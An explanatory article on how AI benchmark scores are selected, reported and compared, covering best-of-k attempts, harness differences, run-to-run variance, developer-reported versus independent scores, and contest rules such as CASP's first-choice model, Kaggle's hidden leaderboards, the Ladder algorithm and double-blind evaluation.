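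Readers can sometimes work out a minimum number of runs from the reported scores. OpenAI tested its models on 20 recent software vulnerabilities and reports success rates of 39.0% and 5.5%. If each task counts as either solved or not, one run can only give a multiple of 5%, and the smallest number of runs that fits both figures is ten. OpenAI says the 5.5%, for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, is an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

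The harness can matter more than the number of attempts. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in its own harness, which changes two settings, and 7.8% for Sol. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists two kinds of harness. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, while the other also preserves its earlier reasoning. In the Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra*, started by kibae, a commenter quotes the scorecard's estimate that Sol would score around 30% in Astra's harness. If that estimate is right, Astra's lead in the same harness is about 70 points instead of 92.

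Safeguards can change which model is being tested. Agentpedia, citing the system card for Claude Fable 5 (an earlier release), reports that the safety fallback took effect in 20.9% of the model's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The card describes repeats more precisely for SWE-bench Verified, where the score is an average over five trials.

When a company launches a model, the scores it reports for rival models often come from other companies' announcements. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared four launches from one week in September and found that their tables combined numbers from several sources. Reusing a published score is reasonable if the test conditions match. If they don't, the table may compare a new model, tested with the latest harness and the best settings, with older results for its competitors.

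Reported scores for one competitor, Claude Opus 5, can differ a lot between sources. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Marie found 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables and 68.3% in Meta's. OpenAI's announcement lists 70.2%, with a note that this score used the official settings instead of Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. On AutomationBench, Anthropic gives Opus 5 26.9% and Meta gives it 50.3%. Readers can see that the conditions differed but can't convert one score into the other.

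xAI took a different approach for Grok 4.6 in August 2026. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026) quotes a footnote saying that each rival's score is the best of its self-reported or publicly available results. Taking the best of several scores favours the rivals, and seven of the ten top scores in the table belong to them.

### Matching attempts, cost or the whole curve

The simplest fair comparison gives every system the same number of attempts and the same selector. OpenAI gave both models the same number of attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% in one and 68.7% within four. Astra leads by 32 points with one attempt each and by about 31 with four. Its lead would be 19 points if only Sol had four attempts,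 and 43 if only Astra did.

Comparing scores at the same k can mislead when one system's attempts cost more. On CursorBench, a coding test, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 70% at $8.23 per task and Claude Fable 5 a score of 70.5% at $17.32. Two attempts with Opus 5 would cost $16.46, slightly less than one with Fable 5, and at least one of the two would succeed on between 70% and 91% of tasks. Choosing between them at random would still score 70%, so any selector that beat random choice would probably put Opus 5 ahead at roughly equal cost, if the selector was cheap.

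A budget can also be set in time, which may matter more than money to someone waiting for an answer. The o3 preview showed that time and cost can grow at very different rates. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports both. The model scored 65 on the company's index, the highest of the 74 models ranked, but each task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes.

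Comparing systems at a single budget can also mislead, because the leader may change as the number of attempts grows. Plotting each system's score against its cost is the most informative option. ARC Prize does this on its leaderboard and connects the points for each model at different levels of reasoning. The curves stop at a total cost of $10,000 per run, which would exclude the July runs of Opus 5 ($20,700) and Sol ($25,100) on ARC-AGI-3.

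Suppose a rival system had scored 80% on ARC-AGI-1 at $260 per puzzle. That is higher than the o3 preview's score in its cheaper run and lower than its score in the more expensive one, so we can't tell from the published scores which system is better at that price. If o3's score rose linearly with the logarithm of its cost, it would have reached about 81% at $260, slightly ahead of the rival. This is a guess based on only two points, and a third run near $260 would be more useful than another at either of the original costs.

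### Averages and error bars

Two systems' scores can differ by chance even when the test conditions are identical. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Single-attempt scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across runs. The variation was largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively.

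They recommend running such small tests at least ten times and reporting the average and standard deviation. Averaging r runs divides the standard error by √r without changing the expected score, whereas reporting the best run inflates the expected score.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten would be about 36%, almost as high as the average for DeepScaleR, which other researchers built by training this model further.

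| Model | Average of ten runs | Standard deviation between runs | Lead over the original model | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, the original | 28.7% | 4.8 | – | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 6.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 7.7 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 6.6 | 8.3 | 2.6 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks. In these runs, none of the three leads exceeds its standard error. DeepScaleR's lead is more than three times its standard error, and Hochlehnert and colleagues also found significant improvements for it on other benchmarks.

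Repeating the runs doesn't remove every source of error. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the same model's score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even when they averaged over several seeds. Another model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another.

Extra runs also don't make the 30 questions more representative. R1-Distill's average score and its variation between runs give an estimate of how much its success rate varies from question to question. If the 30 questions were a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, that variation alone would give the score a standard error of about 6.7 points. Ten runs reduce the run-to-run error to 1.5 points but don't reduce the 6.7-point error from the choice of questions.

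When two systems answer the same questions, part of this error cancels, because a hard set of questions lowers both scores. The comparison can account for this by scoring each question +1 if only system A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. A's lead is the average of these numbers, and the standard error of that lead is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions.

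Suppose systems A and B are tested on the same 100 questions. Both solve 50, only A solves 10, only B solves 5, and neither solves 35. A leads by 60% to 55%.

| Method | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the two scores as independent | 7.0 points | −8.7 to 18.7 |
| Pair the results by question | 3.8 points | −2.5 to 12.5 |
| Pair the results, with 400 questions in the same proportions | 1.9 points | 1.2 to 8.8 |

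Only the larger test shows that A is better. If each system is run several times, the calculation starts from its average score on each question. The calculation needs results for each question, so readers can't do it from the two overall scores that most announcements give.

Ordinary error bars are still enough to confirm a large lead. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports single-attempt scores with margins of error of about 6 points. Fable 5's 65.5% is clearly ahead of the next model's 45.3%. The four models behind it lie within 4.5 points of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance.

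### Are developers' own scores inflated?

The Open-RS results suggest that published gains often shrink when someone else repeats the test. Epoch AI found much smaller differences for leading developers when it compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own runs of one model from each of eight companies. It took most of the published scores from the developers' announcements and documentation.

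| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI found no sign that developers had raised their scores by voting among many answers. Mistral had not published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that the company had endorsed.

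The test could have missed a small bias. Epoch AI's standard errors of 2 to 3 points are about what the choice of questions alone would produce. Both sets of scores come from the same questions, so that part of the error should mostly cancel, and the test probably allowed too large a difference. Six of the seven developer-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of seven would be higher only about one time in 16. The average difference for the seven is 1.1 points, so any inflation was small compared with the 16 points that voting added to Grok 3's AIME score.

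A larger gap appeared on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that OpenAI had claimed over 25% for o3, while Epoch AI's later test gave about 10%. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version, and the set of problems changed between the two tests, so the gap doesn't measure inflation alone.

Epoch AI's reassuring result covers only one benchmark, GPQA, and models released between 2023 and 2025. GPQA questions have short answers that are easy to grade, so developers have few settings to choose. Tests of agents involve many more choices. The two scores for Opus 5 on AutomationBench, 26.9% and 50.3%, differ by far more than any pair in Epoch AI's table. Such a gap can arise even if neither company misreported its result.

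## Which rules keep such scores honest?

Contest organisers try to keep scores comparable by setting rules for how many answers count and who chooses them before anyone sees the scores. Each rule blocks only some ways of raising a score, and most make scores noisier, cost money or reduce feedback.

### Naming a first choice

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) is a recurring contest in which research groups predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and related molecules. In the 2026 round, a team may submit up to five predicted structures, called models, per target. The team ranks its models by confidence, and Model 1 is its first choice.

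Assessors can then score Model 1, which gives a best-of-k result, and the best of the five, which gives the counterpart of pass@5.

CASP's assessors have traditionally put the main emphasis on Model 1. *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category* calls it unfair to compare single models from one group with models "cherry-picked from a set of five" from another. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* gives a practical reason for ranking the models: users are likely to look mainly at the top one.

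The two scores can differ noticeably. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* scores how accurately groups placed drug-like molecules against proteins, from 0 to 1. The average across groups was 0.30 for Model 1 and 0.37 for the best of up to five models, almost a quarter higher. The same two groups led both rankings, but the order below them changed.

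Group rankings for predicting protein complexes also depended on the rule. KiharaLab ranked first or second among 86 groups when only Model 1 counted, depending on how the ranking treated poor results, but fourth or sixth when the best of five models counted. The group's own paper, *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16*, presents the difference as evidence that the group chose well among its models.

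Most groups found it difficult to choose their best model as Model 1. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports how often a group's Model 1 was the best of its five, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. Most leading groups were below 40%, and AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system, was at 25%. One group, PEZYFoldings, reached 58%. These percentages don't measure how much worse Model 1 was than the group's best model. If a group's five models are nearly identical, picking the second best barely lowers its score.

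AF3 did better on single proteins. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that the AF3 server rose to second place when only first models counted, and was not statistically worse than the leader. The assessors thought this was probably because AF3 had become better at ranking its own models.

The first-choice rule barely restricts participants, since they can still use their other four submissions to try different methods. But it doesn't limit how many models a group generates before choosing five, and many leading CASP16 groups generated very large numbers of models.

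The rule also leaves open whether a human made the choice, so CASP runs a separate class for automatic servers. Servers have 72 hours to respond without human intervention, while other groups usually have two weeks and may use any mix of expertise and software. Because the other groups also get more time, the difference in scores doesn't measure human judgment alone.

### Two guesses and a single run

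ARC Prize's grid puzzles allow two guesses each, and a system gets credit if either is right. If each guess had an independent chance p of being right, the second would add p(1 − p) to the expected score, which is at most 25 percentage points. Every system gets two guesses, so ARC scores can be compared with each other, but not with scores from a benchmark that allows only one.

The limit covers only submitted answers. The o3 preview generated up to 1,024 samples per puzzle but submitted no more than two answers. A spending limit restricts attempts more directly. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* allows at most $10,000 for a run on the semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize does not publish but does send to the companies' servers during testing. The o3 preview had two runs on those puzzles, and only the six-sample run would qualify today.

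For its Verified Leaderboard, ARC Prize tests models itself and uses a single run. This prevents a developer from picking the best of several identical runs, but it doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. ARC Prize also often tests a model at several levels of reasoning effort, so anyone who quotes only the highest result is still picking the best of several scores.

Outside researchers can have an open-source system verified if its scores on the public and semi-private puzzles differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. This check can catch a system that its developers fitted to the public puzzles, but a narrow limit can also reject one that they didn't. Suppose each set had 100 puzzles drawn from the same pool, and a system could solve half of that pool. Its two scores would differ by more than 3 points about 60% of the time. Wrongful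 rejection is less likely when a system's score is close to 0% or 100%.

ARC Prize tells developers not to use its tests to improve a model step by step, and it doesn't let sponsors delay or withhold results. It publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release. The policy sets no publication date for a version that is never released, so it doesn't fully rule out the kind of undisclosed testing that took place on Chatbot Arena.

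### Choosing before the hidden scores appear

Kaggle divides each competition's test cases at random into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for all of them without knowing which are which. During the competition they see only their public scores, and the private scores determine the winner.

Kaggle commonly asks each team to nominate two submissions for the final ranking before it reveals the private scores. Even if a team has made a hundred submissions, only those two can benefit from luck on the private cases.

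Staff at DrivenData, another competition platform, explained in a forum thread started by BorisV that a team didn't have to choose a submission because its best-performing one counted automatically. One participant objected that this gives a big advantage to people who submit more and could turn the contest into a lottery. Another said that changing only a model's random seed could move it to fourth or fifth place on the public leaderboard, which created an incentive to keep resubmitting the same model.

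A third objection was that the rule favours erratic models. In an invented example of how this can happen, a steady model averages 80.0% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between its versions, while an erratic model averages 79.8% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

| What counts | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| One submission, chosen in advance | 80.00% | 79.80% |
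| The better of two, chosen in advance | 80.11% | 80.08% |
| The best of 90, chosen after scoring | 80.49% | 81.03% |

The steady model is the better one to use, and it leads under the first two rules. The erratic model wins under the third.

DrivenData's staff replied that every team has a limited number of submissions and that public scores give some indication of which will do best. In another thread, started by wdong, they said that contest allowed three submissions a day, or 90 in a month. The limit reduces the advantage of submitting often, but doesn't remove it. One benefit of the automatic rule is that no team loses because it nominated the wrong submission. The staff said their format reflected years of experience, but gave no figures on how often luck had decided a contest.

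### How much do public leaderboards mislead?

A hidden test set matters only if people would otherwise fit their systems to the visible scores, which some have done. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with almost 2,000 participants. One team, which had adjusted its program semi-automatically to raise its public score, led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. Chan and colleagues found similar overfitting in some Kaggle submissions, so they chose the private leaderboards for MLE-bench.

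Such cases seem to be unusual. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average public score was within 2 percentage points of the average private score, and it was about as likely to be lower as higher.

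Five competitions had larger gaps, and all five had unusual test sets. In one, the public and private cases were not random samples from the same source. Another drew all its data from seven people. The other three had public or private sets of only 90 to 209 cases.

In the four largest accuracy competitions, unexpectedly large gaps between public and private scores, a sign of overfitting, were most common in the top 10% of submissions. The gaps were still small, at about 1 percentage point or less. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, likewise finds that public and private scores generally rise together, though both vary considerably.

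Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reusing a test set make results more reliable. They found little overfitting in the Kaggle competitions they studied, but Kaggle limited the rate of submissions and hid the private scores, so their data can't show how much people would overfit without those rules.

It is also weaker evidence about small benchmarks. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting, but Terminal-Bench 4.0, a current test of coding agents, has 66 tasks.

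### The Ladder

Organisers can also limit what participants learn from each submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed an algorithm that shows a new score only when it is clearly better than the participant's previous best. The organiser first sets a step size, such as 1 percentage point. For each submission, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It calculates the submission's error rate on the hidden answers.
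2. It checks whether this is lower than the participant's published best by more than one step.
3. If so, it rounds the new error rate to the nearest step and publishes it.
4. If not, it shows the old best again.

Here is an invented example with a step of 1 point:

| Submission | Actual error rate | Must be below | Published best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3% | – | 24% |
| 2 | 23.6% | 23% | 24% |
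| 3 | 22.8% | 23% | 23% |
| 4 | 22.2% | 22% | 23% |
| 5 | 21.4% | 22% | 21% |

The participant never learns that the second submission was slightly better than the first, or the fourth slightly better than the third. Such small differences may be luck, and a participant who sees them can exploit them.

Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each list kept matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

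Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden answers and the attacker submits 1,000 random lists. The best-scoring list would get about 52.6% on average. The majority vote would get about 61%, although its true accuracy on new cases would still be 50%. Using the feedback to build a new list raises the score much more than picking the best old one. With only 90 submissions, the vote would get about 53%, so a daily limit on submissions helps too.

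The Ladder resists the attack because it limits how often the published score can change. With a step of 1 point, the score can improve on at most about 100 submissions, however many are made. From every other response, the participant learns only that there was no clear improvement.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the published best score is very likely to be close to the true best. With k submissions and n test cases, the maximum error is at most a constant times

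(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error that grows with √(k/n). If k rises from 100 to 10,000 with n = 4,000, √(k/n) becomes ten times as large, while the limit on the Ladder's error grows by only about 11%.

The guarantee is loose for small test sets. With 4,000 cases and 1,000 submissions, the expression comes to about 16 percentage points before multiplying by the constant. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attacks, the Ladder's error was much smaller, about the error expected from the luckiest of the random lists. The simulations used a version of the Ladder that sets its step size from how much the errors of the new submission and the previous best differ from case to case.

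Blum and Hardt tested how much the Ladder harms honest participants by applying it to 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings barely changed. Among the top ten on the private leaderboard, only the sixth and eighth places swapped. The contest had already shown little overfitting, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm but doesn't show that it was needed there.

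*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in Blum and Hardt's method that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. If a participant had 30 accounts, as Baidu's team did on ImageNet, the organiser would need roughly 30 times as many test cases. Blum and Hardt also describe a variant that tracks the score at each rank instead of each team's best, and so doesn't assume that everyone has only one account.

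The Ladder works only if the organiser keeps the answers secret. If a benchmark's answers are public, developers can score their own models as often as they like and see the exact results.

### The reusable holdout

A research team also gets feedback when it checks its ideas against a holdout set, which is data kept out of training. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) illustrate the danger with a simulation on purely random data. Their simulated analyst had 10,000 cases in each of the training and holdout sets, and 10,000 variables, none related to the outcome. The analyst picked 500 variables that seemed to predict the outcome in both sets and combined them. The resulting program appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the holdout set, though no program could really do better than 50%.

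Their solution, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that sits between the analyst and the holdout set. When the analyst asks how well an idea works, the algorithm compares its average result on the training set with its average result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. After returning a fixed number of holdout results, it stops answering.

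In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and reported an accuracy within about 4 points of the truth. In a second experiment, 20 variables were weakly connected to the outcome, and the analyst could still use them to build a good program. Dwork and colleagues used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover these results.

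The Ladder and Thresholdout both limit what they reveal about the test data by giving an uninformative answer most of the time. The Ladder reveals a score only when a submission beats the previous best, and Thresholdout only when the training data would mislead the analyst. Thresholdout can answer many kinds of questions, while the Ladder tracks only the best score, but Thresholdout needs a training set to compare with and the Ladder needs only the submissions. ARC Prize's comparison of public and semi-private scores is based on a similar idea, without the noise or the budget.

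### Independent testing and repeated runs

Developers have less room to select a favourable result if someone else runs the test. In First Proof's second and third rounds, for example, the organisers ran each system once. But an outside tester also becomes responsible for technical faults, such as the server errors that caused ProofCouncil to miss a problem in June.

The tester must also choose a harness, which can favour one model over another, so ARC Prize reports results from its two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses separately.

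Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs some tests several times. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the number of runs for each of the nine tests in version 5.0 of its index. The last column below shows the calculated run-to-run standard error for a model with a 50% chance of success on every task, the noisiest case.

| Test | Tasks | Runs per task | Weight in the index | Standard error (points) |
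|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | 0.9 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 1.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 1 | 5% | 2.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 3 | 15% | 2.5 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5 | 5% | 2.2 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 | 1 | 15% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | 15% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 10% | 3.6 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | 5 | 10% | 3.5 |

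Smaller tests generally get more runs, except for AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks and one run despite being one of the four tests with the highest weight. Across the other eight tests, the repeated runs lower the largest possible run-to-run error in the index from about 1.5 points to 0.9. This calculation doesn't apply to AA-Briefcase because it uses pairwise comparisons between models.

The two coding tests in the index, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0, each have three runs per task. Artificial Analysis scores Terminal-Bench by pass@1, so the repeated runs don't give an agent extra chances to pass a task. Pass@1 scoring doesn't limit how many drafts an agent may write and test within a run.

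Repeated runs are expensive. If each of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks cost $26.54, the average that Artificial Analysis reports for Claude Fable 5.2, one more run of them all would cost about $1,750.

### Penalties for wrong answers

First Proof used negative scores to discourage wrong proofs. Artificial Analysis uses milder measures. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. On AutomationBench-AA, an agent gets no credit for a task if it violates a guardrail, even if it achieves the objective.

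Some scoring rules reward a system for reporting its uncertainty accurately. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* asks participants to write programs that predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. A program that exaggerates its confidence gets a worse score on average. If the true chance is 70%, predicting 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21, while predicting 1 gives 0.30.

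The CASP16 assessors of drug-like molecules instead used an average that penalises skipped targets, which encourages teams to submit even when they have little confidence. This makes sense when a poor guess is still useful, but if checking wrong answers is expensive, it makes sense to penalise those.

A penalty works only if a system can recognise its own mistakes, which Humanize apparently could not do in First Proof's October round.

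### Fresh questions and sealed answers

If test questions don't exist until submissions close, no one can fit a system to them. The K Prize, a contest for AI coding systems, began collecting its questions only after that point. Konwinski, in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, reports that 616 teams entered the first round. This method delays results. It also makes rounds hard to compare, because each new set of questions may be easier or harder than the last.

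Stanford AIMS scores each submission on a fresh draw of up to 1,000 recorded responses that it has never released. This makes it hard to fit a program to particular questions, but identical code can get different scores on two draws by chance, so a leaderboard that kept each team's best score would reward resubmission. The organisers scheduled a final scoring pass for the deadline of 30 November 2026.

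Participants who run their own systems can commit to their answers before the official solutions come out. One way is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the answer file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash to check that the file hasn't changed. Participants can also send their answers to the organisers before the deadline, as Google DeepMind's team did in First Proof's February round.

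A time stamp proves that an answer existed by a certain time, but not that it was the only one. Someone could seal ten different answers and later reveal only the correct one. Organisers can prevent this by accepting one sealed file per team, with one first choice marked for each problem.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind test

An outside tester usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer might see them. Otherwise, the developer has to hand over the model, which it may not want to do. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoided both problems. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a sealed computing environment that runs the model on the tester's questions without revealing the questions to the developer or the model to the tester.

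The environment, called a secure enclave, runs on Google Cloud. The developer and the tester each submit confidential files, and cryptographic checks verify that both sets stay private. The model then answers the tester's questions inside the enclave. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's responses, and the testers could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software that coordinates the process.

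The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. AVERI ran tests with unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran tests with its own. In a 2024 trial of the software, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used an old public model and public data, so neither side had secrets to protect.

The method mainly addresses contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in advance. It can also limit feedback, since a developer that sees neither questions nor responses has little to fit its model to. Isaac and colleagues don't discuss how many attempts a model may make or who chooses among them. A developer could still test ten versions in the enclave and announce the best score, unless the tester publishes every result. The tester also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers will use.

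Outside testing may become more common. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. This access is most useful for checking best-of-k scores if it includes a record of every run.

### What a report should disclose

Existing contests and testers already require or publish most of the information a reader needs to interpret a best-of-k score.

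| Information | Why it matters | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts per problem | The score can't be interpreted without k | Artificial Analysis lists the runs for each test |
| Selector and the information it used | A human expert or hidden tests may have made the choice | CASP requires an abstract describing each group's methods |
| Time of the choice | A choice made after grading turns the score into pass@k | CASP groups mark Model 1 when they submit |
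| Results of all attempts | Readers can calculate pass@1 and the selection gap | ARC Prize publishes outputs and scores for each public task |
| Blanks and failed runs | Leaving them out raises the success rate | ARC Prize explains why it omits a reasoning level |
| Cost | A higher score may only reflect a larger budget | ARC Prize calculates cost from retail prices |
| Repeats of the whole test | One run doesn't show how much the score varies | Artificial Analysis repeats five of its nine tests |
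| Harness and reasoning effort | Either can change the score more than k does | Stanford AIMS treats one model in two harnesses as two systems |

CASP enforces its rule on methods by telling groups that without an abstract they will get no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference.

Developers' announcements, such as those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are less complete. Bjarnason and colleagues found similar gaps in papers on coding agents.

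A full disclosure can fit in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "The system made eight attempts at each of 100 problems. Before grading, a second model without access to the correct answers chose one attempt per problem, leaving six problems blank. The chosen answers were correct on 52 problems. Pass@1 was 41% and pass@8 was 68%. Each problem cost $4, including the selector. Two more runs of the whole test with the same settings scored 50% and 54%."

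A reader can work out from this that selection added 11 points to the single-attempt score and that a perfect selector would have added another 16. If the developer also releases the graded attempts, others can check the figures and try a different selector on the same answers.
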